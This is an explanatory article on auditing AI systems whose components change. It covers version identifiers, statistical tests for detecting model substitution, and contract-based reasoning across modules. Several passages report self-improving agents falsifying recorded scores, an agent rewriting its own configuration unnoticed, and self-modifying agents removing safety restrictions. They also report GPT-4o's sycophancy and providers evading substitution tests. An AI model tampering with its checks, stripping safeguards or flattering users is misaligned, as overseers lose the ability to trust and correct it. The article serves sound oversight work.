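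In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to search published records of self-improving agents for edits that broke an integrity rule, such as falsifying a recorded score. The model flagged at least one such edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 73.6% of Hyperagents' rounds, but these figures are one model's judgements and not verified counts.

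All of these results come from laboratories, and the evidence from everyday use is mostly anecdotal. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the safety of AI that keeps generating new behaviour, cites a report about OpenClaw, a software agent that people run on their own accounts. In that report, the agent had scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent called Live-SWE-Agent rebuilds its own tools while working on a problem, so a configuration may not last for even one request.

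Repairs have only partly helped. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that the self-modifying agent it presents may remove safety restrictions from its harness, and advises keeping safeguards outside the harness and reviewing the new code before use. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats as an open question whether a system can preserve a safety property through repeated self-modification with no human input.

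### Bound and unbound claims

After a system changes in any of these ways, an earlier audit finding may still be true, may now be false, or may be impossible to check. Ristea and Mavroudis provide terms to distinguish these cases.

A resolution maps an identifier, such as a product name or version number, to a particular configuration, or to nothing if the identifier no longer works. For a hosted AI product, the provider's servers resolve the identifier each time a request arrives.

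An identifier has referential stability if it leads to the same configuration every time somebody uses it within a given context. The context can be a period of time, a region, a group of users or a combination of these. In symbols, the identifier i is stable under the resolution r over the context C if there is one configuration s such that

r(i; c) = s for every observation c in C

Stability therefore depends on the context as well as the name. A product name may be stable for an afternoon but not over a month, or within France but not across Europe. Software engineers compute some identifiers from the contents of a file, so each one refers to the same contents everywhere and stops matching if anybody alters the file. They deliberately reassign other names, such as the label for the latest version of a program.

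A claim about a system is bound if its identifier is stable over the whole context in which people will rely on the claim, and unbound otherwise. For example, the finding that the claims assistant wrongly refuses fewer than 0.1% of eligible applicants combines two assertions: that some configuration had this error rate when the regulator tested it, and that applicants who use the assistant later will reach that configuration. The first can be true even if the second is false.

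An unbound claim may still be true, since the new configuration may be just as accurate as the old one, but the earlier tests no longer show this. If those tests were poor, the claim could have been false even while it was bound. Referential stability only ensures that people who disagree about a finding are arguing about the same system.

Audits before release are especially vulnerable to this problem. The auditor tests one version and wants the result to apply to the version the provider later launches. Unless the provider supplies a reliable identifier, the auditor has only the provider's word that the two versions are the same.

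### GPT-4o and Grok

Ristea and Mavroudis give two examples of findings that no longer described the system they were about. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that its GPT-4o model had become unusually agreeable and reluctant to contradict them. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout.

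If a research group had measured a week earlier how often GPT-4o corrects a user's mistakes, its result might have been right at the time, wrong during the episode, and roughly right again afterwards. Nobody could have detected these changes from the model's name. A second group that tried to repeat the study and got a different answer could not have told whether the first group had made a mistake, its own method was different, or the model had changed.

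In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's chatbot, Grok, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and a bipartisan coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI later deployed as a fix.

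The images are evidence of harm whichever version produced them, so the regulators could act without identifying the version. They would need to identify it to judge the remedy, because the obvious test is to give the old and new versions the same prompts and compare the results. If the regulators can't tell which version is which, a clean result could mean that the correction works or that the prompts reached a configuration that never had the fault.

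### The fingerprint study

Responses from OpenAI's older programming interface include a field called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI says identifies the configuration that served the request. OpenAI advises developers to treat a change in this field as a sign that the system has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis checked whether this field is stable enough to tie a finding to a system. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt 100 times in each measurement, with the same settings, from one account in the United States. Four of the names contain a date, and researchers and auditors widely assume that such names refer to a fixed version.

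| Model name, steadiest first | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even for the steadiest model name, no fingerprint appeared in more than 18.8% of the responses, so two responses picked at random under that name would have the same fingerprint at most 18.8% of the time. This is because the chance of a match is the sum of the fingerprints' squared shares, which can't be larger than the largest share. For gpt-4.1, the limit is 7.2%.

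The fingerprints seem to reflect something real about the servers. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which is consistent with OpenAI's documentation that requests for gpt-4o go to that version. The versions dated May and November 2024 shared no fingerprints with any other name.

However, the study does not show that the models' behaviour changed, because it counted fingerprints without comparing answers. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint depends on. A different type of chip or a new release of the serving software might produce a new fingerprint while the answers stay the same. Ristea and Mavroudis regard this variation as noise that outside tests for a changed model must tolerate. The study also can't detect differences between users or regions, because it used one account in one country.

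It does establish that auditors can't use the field as an identifier, because it changes on most requests and so can't single out the one change that matters. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer interface doesn't include it. Attestation, in which secure hardware certifies the configuration behind an answer, could identify systems better, but only if the provider takes part.

### How long an audited configuration stays in service

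Periodic audits are the usual response to a changing system, and a short calculation shows how much they cover. Suppose material changes to the claims assistant, meaning changes that could affect something the regulator has tested, arrive at random once a week on average. The regulator audits at the start of each quarter, which has 13 weeks. The chance that the audited configuration is still in service after t weeks is e^(−t). With λ changes a week and T weeks between audits, the average share of the time for which it is in service is

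(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT) = (1 − e^(−13)) / 13 ≈ 0.077

The audited configuration is therefore in service for seven of the quarter's 91 days (about 8%), and for the other 84 days applicants use a system that the regulator hasn't tested.

More frequent audits help, but the regulator would have to audit every 11 days to have the audited configuration in service half the time, and about every day and a half to have it in service 90% of the time. Such schedules are hardly possible when the 3,000 test claims alone take 30 days. The chance of no material change during those 30 days is about 1.4%, so nearly every audit would test a mixture of configurations.

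Releasing changes less often would help more. If the supplier grouped its changes into one release a quarter and the regulator audited the system immediately after each release, the finding could apply for nearly the whole quarter. But corrections, including those for safety faults, would also have to wait for the next release.

The calculation assumes that changes arrive independently and that old configurations never return. If changes tend to arrive in clusters, the audited configuration lasts longer on average than the 8% figure implies. A rollback, like the one OpenAI made with GPT-4o, can also bring back a tested configuration. But the weekly rate counts only the supplier's changes. If each new note in the assistant's memory counts as a material change, the configuration may last only minutes, even with quarterly releases.

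### Which changes should void a finding?

A supplier could fairly object that most changes are irrelevant to most findings. For example, a new font in the letters is no reason to repeat an audit of eligibility decisions. Ristea and Mavroudis allow for this by defining a name as unstable when it leads to "more than one materially different configuration". If only one in ten of the weekly changes is relevant to a given finding, then by the same formula, with λ = 0.1, the finding stays current for about 56% of the quarter instead of 8%.

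It is hard to identify that one change in advance. Before the experiments, few reviewers would have expected notes on ordinary programming problems to affect whether an agent refuses to write harmful code, or a step that picks the best of three answers to make a system more dangerous. In both cases the damage appeared in a different kind of behaviour from the one the change concerned, so a reviewer who considers only the function a change is meant to affect will miss effects like these.

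Testing each change before accepting it is better than guessing, but still unreliable. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) examined agents that keep lessons from past tasks and check each new lesson before storing it. The check's verdict matched the agent's later results on new tasks only about 56% of the time. Safeguards reduced the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%, a drawback of stricter checks that suppliers will notice.

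Changes that are immaterial one at a time can also add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a system loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules in each generation. No single step would raise an alarm, but after 50 generations the system would retain only about 60% (0.99⁵⁰) of its original compliance. Comparing each version with the one the auditor tested, rather than only with the one before it, would reveal the loss.

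The effect of a change can also depend on the surrounding modules. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) points out that new model weights change how a model fails, which makes older checks in the harness obsolete. In the claims assistant, the retry unit catches the small model's failures because the model leaves a field empty when it is unsure. A new small model that guesses instead might be more accurate on average, but the retry unit would never catch its mistakes.

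The experiments show that harmless-looking changes can have large effects, but not how often this happens in commercial products. They studied harm in agents that learned or reorganised themselves with little supervision, and mainly tested whether the agents refused dangerous requests. Those refusals may be more fragile than the ability to add up a payslip. A supplier's figure of one in ten is therefore a guess, and the supplier has a reason to guess low because a material change means another audit. Laws that require a new assessment after a "substantial modification" still need somebody to judge which changes count.

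A regulator can rely less on that judgement by writing the conditions into the finding. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that developers should treat changes to an agent's harness like changes to safety-critical software, with a fixed set of tests to rerun, rules that no change may break, and a way to undo the change. For the claims assistant, the finding on wrongful refusals could state that it lapses when the supplier replaces either model, alters the eligibility checkers or lets the memory influence anything except routing. After any other change, the supplier would rerun a set of test claims chosen by the regulator and compare the results with those from the original audit. The regulator would still miss harmful changes that this set does not cover, and would have to trust the supplier to report changes.

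## Can an outsider tell from the outputs that the inside has changed?

An overseer can also run statistical tests on the outputs to look for signs of change, without the supplier's help. Researchers have developed these tests mostly for a single language model behind an API, so not all of them transfer to a system with nine modules.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Because a language model's wording varies, one unfamiliar answer doesn't show that the system has changed. An overseer has to compare collections of answers with a two-sample test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if both collections came from the same source. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, the overseer concludes that the source has changed. An unchanged system will therefore cause a false alarm in about one test in 20. A test's power is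 the share of real changes it detects.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this idea to AI services. An overseer can check whether a company is serving a public model faithfully by running its own copy of the model and using those answers as the reference. It can check whether a service has changed over time by using answers it collected earlier from the same service. The regulator of the claims assistant has no copy of the assistant, so it has to use old letters as the reference, and can do so only if it kept them.

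The test needs a measure of how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculate

difference = (average similarity among old answers) + (average similarity among new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new answers)

Suppose two old letters begin "your claim is approved" and "your claim is granted", and two new ones begin "we approve your claim" and "we accept your claim". If each word is a token, the two old letters match in three positions, as do the two new ones, but no old letter matches a new one in any position. The difference is 3 + 3 − (2 × 0) = 6. If old and new letters had also matched in three positions on average, it would have been 3 + 3 − (2 × 3) = 0.

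To test whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, the overseer can pool all the letters, divide them at random into two groups, recalculate the difference and repeat this many times. The overseer raises the alarm if the real division gives a larger difference than 95% of the random ones. Four letters are too few for this test.

Gao and colleagues collected an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, or 250 answers from each source. They tried the test on models they had quantised (stored with less precise numbers, which makes them cheaper to run) or watermarked (biased towards certain words to make their text recognisable). The median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%, though the test was much weaker against the mildest form of quantisation. It also detected further training more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples.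 Training on computer code affected how a model continued paragraphs from Wikipedia, so an overseer may notice a change without knowing which topic it concerned.

Researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Some services' answers differed more from the released model's than a different model's answers would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

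### Word counts and ranks

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) reduced each text to one number, such as its word count or a score for how positive it sounds. It compared the numbers with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two samples in the share of texts below any given value. If 40% of the old letters and 55% of the new ones have fewer than 200 words, the gap is at least 0.15.

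The test needs only text, but a lot of it. Dima and colleagues mixed the outputs of two older OpenAI models in different proportions. With 11,000 texts in each sample, they used word counts to detect a shift of three percentage points in the mixture 97% of the time, but never detected a two-point shift. With 22,000 texts, they detected 84% of two-point shifts and no one-point shifts.

A short calculation explains this limit. For two samples of n texts each, the gap has to exceed about

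1.36 × √(2/n)

before the test raises an alarm at the 5% level. For 22,000 texts, this threshold is 0.013. If a new model writes 1% of the texts, the share below any given length can move by at most 0.01, which is too little. The threshold falls to 0.01 only at about 37,000 texts per sample.

At 100 test claims a day, the regulator would need 110 days to collect even 11,000 letters. The agency, which handles 200,000 claims a year, would have that many in 20 days. But its applicants vary from month to month, and a run of complicated claims could lengthen the letters without any change to the assistant.

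An overseer with a reference copy of the model can learn more from each request. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the overseer sends each prompt once to the service and 100 times to its own copy. The overseer then uses the copy to rank each token in an answer among the possible next tokens, and averages the logarithms of these ranks to measure how unusual the answer is.

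The overseer then ranks the service's answer against the local copy's 100 answers by how unusual it is. If it is more unusual than 37 of them, its position is 0.37. When the service runs the same model as the copy, the positions for many prompts spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster in one part of that range, the models differ.

A check takes 100 requests to the service and 10,000 runs of the copy, and the prompts can be ordinary users' questions. The rank test needs more access than the other two methods. According to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying the computations of AI services, Model Equality Testing needs only samples of text, while the rank test needs the reference model's logits, the scores from which the model calculates the probability of each token. The rank test therefore works only for models whose weights are public.

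### Which substitutions the tests miss

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with Model Equality Testing on quantised models. They varied the share of requests sent to the quantised substitute from none to all, and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that could not detect substitution would still score about 0.05 because of false alarms.

| Substitute for the original model | Rank test | Model Equality Testing |
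|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Both tests often detected models stored with four bits per number, but they did little or no better than chance on the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. They did much better when Zhu and colleagues added hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules. The rank test then scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

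Other approaches have similar gaps. According to Zhu and colleagues, Cai and others found in 2025 that asking a model to identify itself does not reveal a different size, version or level of quantisation, and that a program trained to recognise models by their style also misses quantised ones. Cai and others also showed that a provider can avoid detection by sending only a random share of requests to the substitute. In general, a provider who knows an overseer's probes can defeat these tests.

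### Prompts with two equally likely answers

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) need far fewer requests because they look for prompts that are extremely sensitive to changes in the model. For these prompts, called border inputs, two or more possible first tokens tie as the most likely.

To see why, consider a model choosing between two tokens, A and B, with scores z_A and z_B. Many services let the user set a temperature T, which controls how much chance affects the choice. The probability of A is

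1 / (1 + e^(−(z_A − z_B)/T))

If A and B have the same score, the model picks A half the time at any temperature above zero. Suppose a tiny change to the model raises A's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of A rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an overseer would need about 300,000 requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a handful of requests would be enough.

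At low temperature, an ordinary prompt won't reveal a small change inside the model. If token A's score leads the next token's by 5 before the change and by 5.01 afterwards, the model picks A every time in both cases. Chauvin and colleagues proved that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change vanishes relative to the noise unless the top tokens tie. If they do tie, the signal grows without limit relative to the noise for almost any direction of change.

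Exact ties are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to rounding and small variations between runs. Their method, B3IT, finds border inputs by sending very short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get different answers. They found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider), depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for extra reasoning.

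B3IT then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs. Each later check collects three new answers per input, 15 requests in all, and uses only the first token of each answer. When two first tokens are equally likely, three answers will match by chance a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), so a single input would be unreliable. This will happen on all five inputs in the same check only about once in 1,000 checks (¼⁵).

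Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open models that they had altered by known amounts. They measured how often it ranked a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, where guessing would score 0.5. B3IT scored 0.9, and a year of hourly checks would cost $2.20 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The next best black-box method, a version of Model Equality Testing adapted to zero temperature, scored 0.61 at about the same cost and 0.88 at $67. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the only change was one further training step.

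They also monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of these appears in the public change log of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Most of the others have no independent record to confirm them, so the experiment doesn't show how many alarms were correct.

The regulator can't use B3IT on the claims assistant because the assistant accepts a form rather than a prompt, has no temperature setting and returns a finished letter. The method also failed on two ordinary API endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, and with it the first token. But the regulator could adapt the idea by keeping a set of claims that the assistant sometimes approves and sometimes refuses. A small change in a model or a checker would probably affect these decisions first.

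### Reaching a module that handles few requests

In a composite system, an overseer can run a sensitive test and still miss a change because none of its requests reach the changed module. Suppose the supplier of the claims assistant adds a new model and the router sends it 1% of claims, chosen at random. The chance that n test claims all miss it is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once, the regulator needs

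0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

and must submit 299 claims. The rule of three uses the same arithmetic.

Receiving one letter from the new model is not enough to detect it. The regulator would have 298 letters from the old model and one from the new, with nothing to show which was which. If the new model writes well, its letter will look normal. To expect even 30 letters from it, the regulator would have to submit 3,000 claims. Even with 22,000 texts, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did not detect a 1% shift in the mixture.

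The calculation also assumes that the router assigns each claim independently. Some systems may keep a user on the same server, for example to reuse stored data. If the router assigns 1% of accounts to the new model and leaves them there, a regulator with one test account has a 1% chance of reaching the new model, whether the regulator submits one claim or 10,000. Ten accounts raise the chance to about 9.6%, and a 95% chance takes 299 accounts. If the router reassigns every account once a day, a regulator with one account needs 299 days for a 95% chance.

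A fault that affects a larger share of requests is easier to encounter by sampling requests, but somebody still has to recognise it. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure faults in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, 18 independent requests have a 95% chance of including at least one affected request.

### Has anything changed, what has changed, and does it matter?

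An overseer who receives an alarm has to determine whether the system has really changed, which part changed, and whether the change makes the system less safe. The tests described so far mainly check whether anything has changed, and ordinary operation can make even that result wrong.

Zhu and colleagues audited a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, a company that distributes and runs AI models. The service left out the space at the beginning of each answer. Model Equality Testing compares texts position by position, so the missing space shifted every character by one place, and the test raised an alarm in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, the test raised an alarm in 21% of trials. The rank test, which the missing space did not affect in this way, had raised an alarm in 19%.

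Model answers can also vary with how many requests a server is processing at once and with the type of chip it uses. The fingerprint study suggests that these conditions may differ from one request to the next under a single model name. A more sensitive test will pick up more of this noise. Before relying on such a test, an overseer should run it repeatedly on a system known to be unchanged, which is difficult without the provider's cooperation.

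Frequent testing produces more false alarms. An hourly test with a false-alarm rate of 5% would raise about 438 a year (8,760 × 0.05). Chauvin and colleagues limited the problem in their live experiment by counting only changes that lasted at least four days. But OpenAI reversed its faulty GPT-4o update within four days, so such a rule could miss a similar episode.

Finding out which part changed is harder. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for distinguishing a new model from new instructions. The test offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs with different names, and counts how often the model picks each one. Models acquire preferences among such tools in training, and extra instructions seldom change them. With 20 such situations and 50 requests for each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models.

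Wang and colleagues then added the kind of instructions that providers put in front of a customer's prompt, without changing the models. Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model in 67% of cases and the rank test in 53%, compared with 7% for the tool test. If an overseer runs a text test and the tool test together and only the text test detects a change, new instructions are a more likely cause than a new model.

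Whether these alarms are false depends on what the overseer wants to know. A customer who has paid for a particular model wants to ignore added instructions, but the regulator of the claims assistant wants to detect them, because one new instruction could remove any mention of the right to appeal from every letter. The regulator also can't use the tool test, since the assistant's outputs don't include any choice of tools.

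Suppose the regulator finds that the letters have become shorter. The supplier could have caused this by changing the instructions, replacing the small model, adjusting the router to use the large model more often, or tightening the filter so that it holds back long letters. The direction of a change in the outputs can also mislead the regulator about its cause. Dima and colleagues added a line to Llama 3's instructions that told it to ignore the statement that it was the "darkest and saddest" model ever. The average sentiment of 3,000 book reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. With "brightest and happiest" in place of those words, the average also fell, to 0.48.

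A regulator can't tell whether the assistant has become less safe from a test that compares wording. The wording may change harmlessly, or stay mostly the same after a dangerous change. For example, a new filter that affects only claims with back-payments will not show up in a sample that contains no such claims.

Gao and colleagues note that an overseer can make their test respond to accuracy by checking whether each answer is correct instead of comparing tokens. The regulator can do this with its invented applicants, but the test loses statistical power because each letter then contributes only a yes or a no.

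The loss is severe when errors are rare. Suppose the assistant's rate of wrong decisions doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, adding 200 wrong decisions a year. The regulator would need about 23,500 test claims before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting this with a standard comparison of two proportions. At 100 claims a day, each set would take 235 days. A marked change in the style of the letters might show up in the first 250 test claims.

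### Estimating risk continuously

Instead of testing for a change and then investigating it, an overseer could keep a running estimate of the risk itself. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a way to do this from a system's observed interactions. They define risk as expected harm:

R = Σ L(ω) × p(ω)

ω is a possible outcome, L(ω) is the harm it does and p(ω) is its probability. Suppose the regulator counts a wrongful refusal as one unit of harm and a letter that reveals another person's data as five. If their probabilities are 0.1% and 0.01%, the risk per claim is 0.001 × 1 + 0.0001 × 5 = 0.0015 units.

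CENTRY doesn't observe the harm or these probabilities directly. It treats risk as a set of hidden states and infers them from behaviour. One group of states follows the interaction from moment to moment. Three others change slowly and represent the long-term risk from the system's datasets, its hardware and its models. The program repeats a cycle:

1. It predicts the next interaction between the system and its environment.
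2. It measures how far the real interaction departs from the prediction.
3. It looks for changes in the hidden states that could explain the departure.
4. It updates its model of the system and its rules for intervening.

If the estimated risk from a component becomes too high, CENTRY can restrict the system's use of it. An overseer needs control over the system to do this. A regulator with black-box access could at most use the estimates as a warning.

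The approach makes several assumptions that only partly suit a composite system. It assumes that risk states change slowly, but a supplier can replace a model overnight. Its basic version recognises only three sources of risk. Banerjee and Raju call this a first approximation and say that users could add components for others, such as external tools, human oversight and interactions between AI systems. Somebody would have to know that the claims assistant's router and memory exist before adding them.

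Under stated assumptions, Banerjee and Raju prove limits on false alarms and detection delay, among other guarantees. They also illustrate how the system works with an example. A regulator cannot determine from the proofs or the example whether the assumptions hold for the product it oversees.

They also acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal how much risk each component contributes. CENTRY starts with ratings of the components and revises them using Bayes' rule, which shifts belief towards the explanation that better predicted the evidence. Suppose wrong refusals rise, and the regulator initially thinks a new small model is four times as likely to be the cause as a change in the router. If both would produce exactly the same letters, the odds will still be four to one after a million letters. CENTRY can also learn from records that link particular behaviour to a known cause. Such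 records could separate the two explanations, but only somebody who can see inside the assistant could supply them.

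## Does testing each module show how the whole will behave?

An overseer who can't tell from the outputs which part of a system has changed could ask the supplier to test each part separately. Suppose the supplier of the claims assistant gives the regulator test reports showing that each of its nine modules passed. The regulator still has to infer from those results how the assistant as a whole will make decisions.

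### Contracts between modules

Computer scientists use assume-guarantee reasoning to work out how a whole system will behave from its modules. Each module has a contract made up of an assumption, which states what the module needs from its surroundings, and a guarantee, which states what it delivers if the assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the policy service supplies the wrong limit, the agent can pay out too much without breaking its contract.

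Suppose one module has assumption A and guarantee B, and passes its output to a second module with assumption B and guarantee C. If the input satisfies A, the first module's output satisfies B, so the second module's output satisfies C. The pair therefore has assumption A and guarantee C, and an engineer can establish this without running the two modules together. Repeating the step gives a guarantee for a chain of any length.

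Contracts need more care when modules depend on each other in a loop. In the claims assistant, the router reads notes that earlier claims left in the memory. Suppose the router's contract guarantees correct routing if the notes are correct, and the memory's contract guarantees correct notes if the routing is correct. Both modules could then be wrong from the first claim without breaking either contract, so the engineer also has to show that the memory starts out correct and that neither module can go wrong before the other.

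The method works well on ordinary program code, where an engineer can write exact contracts. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a system in which language models direct a conventional program checker, using a contract for each function. The system found defects in heavily tested software, including bugs in real drivers that the checker could not reach when it analyzed the whole program at once.

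Nobody can write an equally exact contract for a model that drafts letters, but an engineer can write a probabilistic one. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues that AI agents need such contracts to operate safely. If each of the nine modules meets its contract in 99% of claims, all nine do so in at least 91% of claims (100 − 9 × 1), even if their failures are related. This holds only if the assistant uses each module once per claim and the supplier measured the 99% on the kind of input the module receives in use.

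### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A contract can leave out a condition because that condition has always been true. Suppose the checkers' contract assumes only that the income field contains an amount in pounds, and the old small model always entered monthly income. The supplier then replaces that model with one that copies the figure from the payslip. Some employers pay weekly, so the field will sometimes contain weekly income, which still satisfies the contract.

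A household of three now applies with wages of £600 a week, or £2,600 a month, which is over the monthly limit of £1,900. All three checkers compare 600 with 1,900 and vote "eligible". The new model passes its tests because it copies payslips accurately, and the checkers pass theirs because they compare numbers correctly. Specifying "per month" in the contract would have exposed the mismatch, but the supplier had no reason to do so while the old model was in place.

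Rerouting can have a similar effect. If the supplier tested the filter only on the small model's letters, and the router then sends more claims to the large model, the filter receives letters of a kind the supplier never tested it on.

Two modules can each meet their contracts and still produce a wrong decision together. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a bank's fraud check in which a model scores each payment and a rule sends any score of 0.75 or more to a human reviewer. A payment scores 0.72, goes through and turns out to be fraudulent. The model may have scored it too low, or the threshold may be too high for that type of payment. Different teams often own the model and the rule, and each can argue that its part worked.

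*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes two effects of connecting AI agents. Interaction can create failures that no single agent has, as in the weekly wages example. It can also make an existing failure more or less common, and the claims assistant's output filter shows how large that effect can be.

### One filter and ten drafts

Suppose the supplier tests the filter on thousands of unlawful letters that contain another applicant's data, and the filter misses 1% of them. The retry unit also passes its test, because it requests a new draft whenever the filter holds one back. Then the models write one unlawful draft after another for a single claim, and the retry unit submits ten of them to the filter.

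If the filter's misses are independent, the chance that it stops all ten drafts is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. The chance that it lets one through is therefore

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The supplier's figure of 1% is correct for a single letter, but the risk for this claim is nearly ten times as high because the assistant uses the filter ten times. The calculation for the nine modules assumed that it uses each module once. A limit of three drafts would reduce the risk to 3.0%. With no limit, the retry unit would keep submitting drafts until the filter missed one.

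If the ten drafts are almost identical, the filter may treat them all alike, and the risk would stay close to 1%. But if the retry unit passes the filter's reason for rejecting a draft to the model, the model may write later drafts that are harder to catch. The 1% figure would then not apply to those drafts, and the risk could exceed 9.6%.

### Two filters in series

Suppose the supplier now adds a second filter after the first, and it also misses 1% of unlawful letters. The first filter misses 100 out of 10,000 such letters. If the second filter's misses are independent of the first's, it misses one of those 100, so the pair lets through 0.01%.

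If the second filter misses half of what the first one misses, 50 letters get through, or 0.5%, which is 50 times as many as in the first case. The regulator can't tell the two cases apart by reading separate reports on each filter, because the second filter's overall miss rate is 1% in both. In the second case, it misses 50 of the 100 letters that got past the first filter and 50 of the other 9,900.

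Two filters are likely to share blind spots if they share an underlying model or training examples. Checkers that vote can have the same problem. The supplier can measure how much the filters' blind spots overlap by running both on the same letters. Neither module's report would include this test of the combination.

Independence raises the risk when one filter checks ten drafts and lowers it when two filters check one draft, so an overseer can't always treat it as the cautious assumption.

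### Cascades

Each component works on the output of earlier ones, and may add, remove or reformat information or change how a model behaves. A later component can strengthen or cancel the effect of an earlier one. Neumann and Singh call the accumulation of these effects a cascade.

AI supply chains often can't be checked one part at a time, a property that Neumann and Singh call non-modularity. They borrow a comparison between a salad and a blended soup. A cook can take the tomato out of a salad, but if a soup tastes wrong, nobody can remove one ingredient to check it, and the fault may lie in the combination. Loops, repeated calls and conditional branches all contribute to non-modularity. An auditor can still individually test the parts of a system that remain separable.

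A cascade is harder to trace when a system is divided among several firms. Suppose the supplier instructs the models to end every letter with a paragraph on the applicant's right to appeal, while the company hosting them cuts off long answers to save money. The longest letters arrive without that paragraph. The supplier can show that it gave the right instruction, and the host can show that its length limit works as intended. Neumann and Singh point out that such firms can't predict how their changes will combine with other firms' changes, and may be unable to trace a fault afterwards. It may then be unclear who has to repair the system or compensate the people it has harmed.

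Neumann and Singh find that existing audits of language models mostly fall into two groups. Some test a model's abilities, or vary one component and leave the rest alone, and these miss effects that appear only in the assembled product. Others judge a finished application by its outputs, and these may record a harmful effect without being able to determine its cause. The argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how often cascades do harm.

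### Failures between agents

Studies of multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a task, provide some numbers. In 2025 Cemri and others published a taxonomy called MAST, based on traces (records of the steps and messages inside a system) from seven software frameworks. It has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares for a sample of more than 200 traces:

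| Group | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.77% |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% |
| Task verification | 21.30% |

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the study covered more than 1,600 traces. It lists communication breakdowns, conflicting objectives and agents holding different versions of the same information as forms of misalignment between agents. Tests of one agent at a time would probably miss most of these failures. They would also miss some in the first group, such as two agents whose roles overlap because nobody defined them clearly.

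The 37% is a share of recorded failures, so it does not measure how often multi-agent systems fail. The split between groups is also too uncertain to report to two decimal places. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because causes often interact. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, and that language models used as judges can disagree about what caused a failure.

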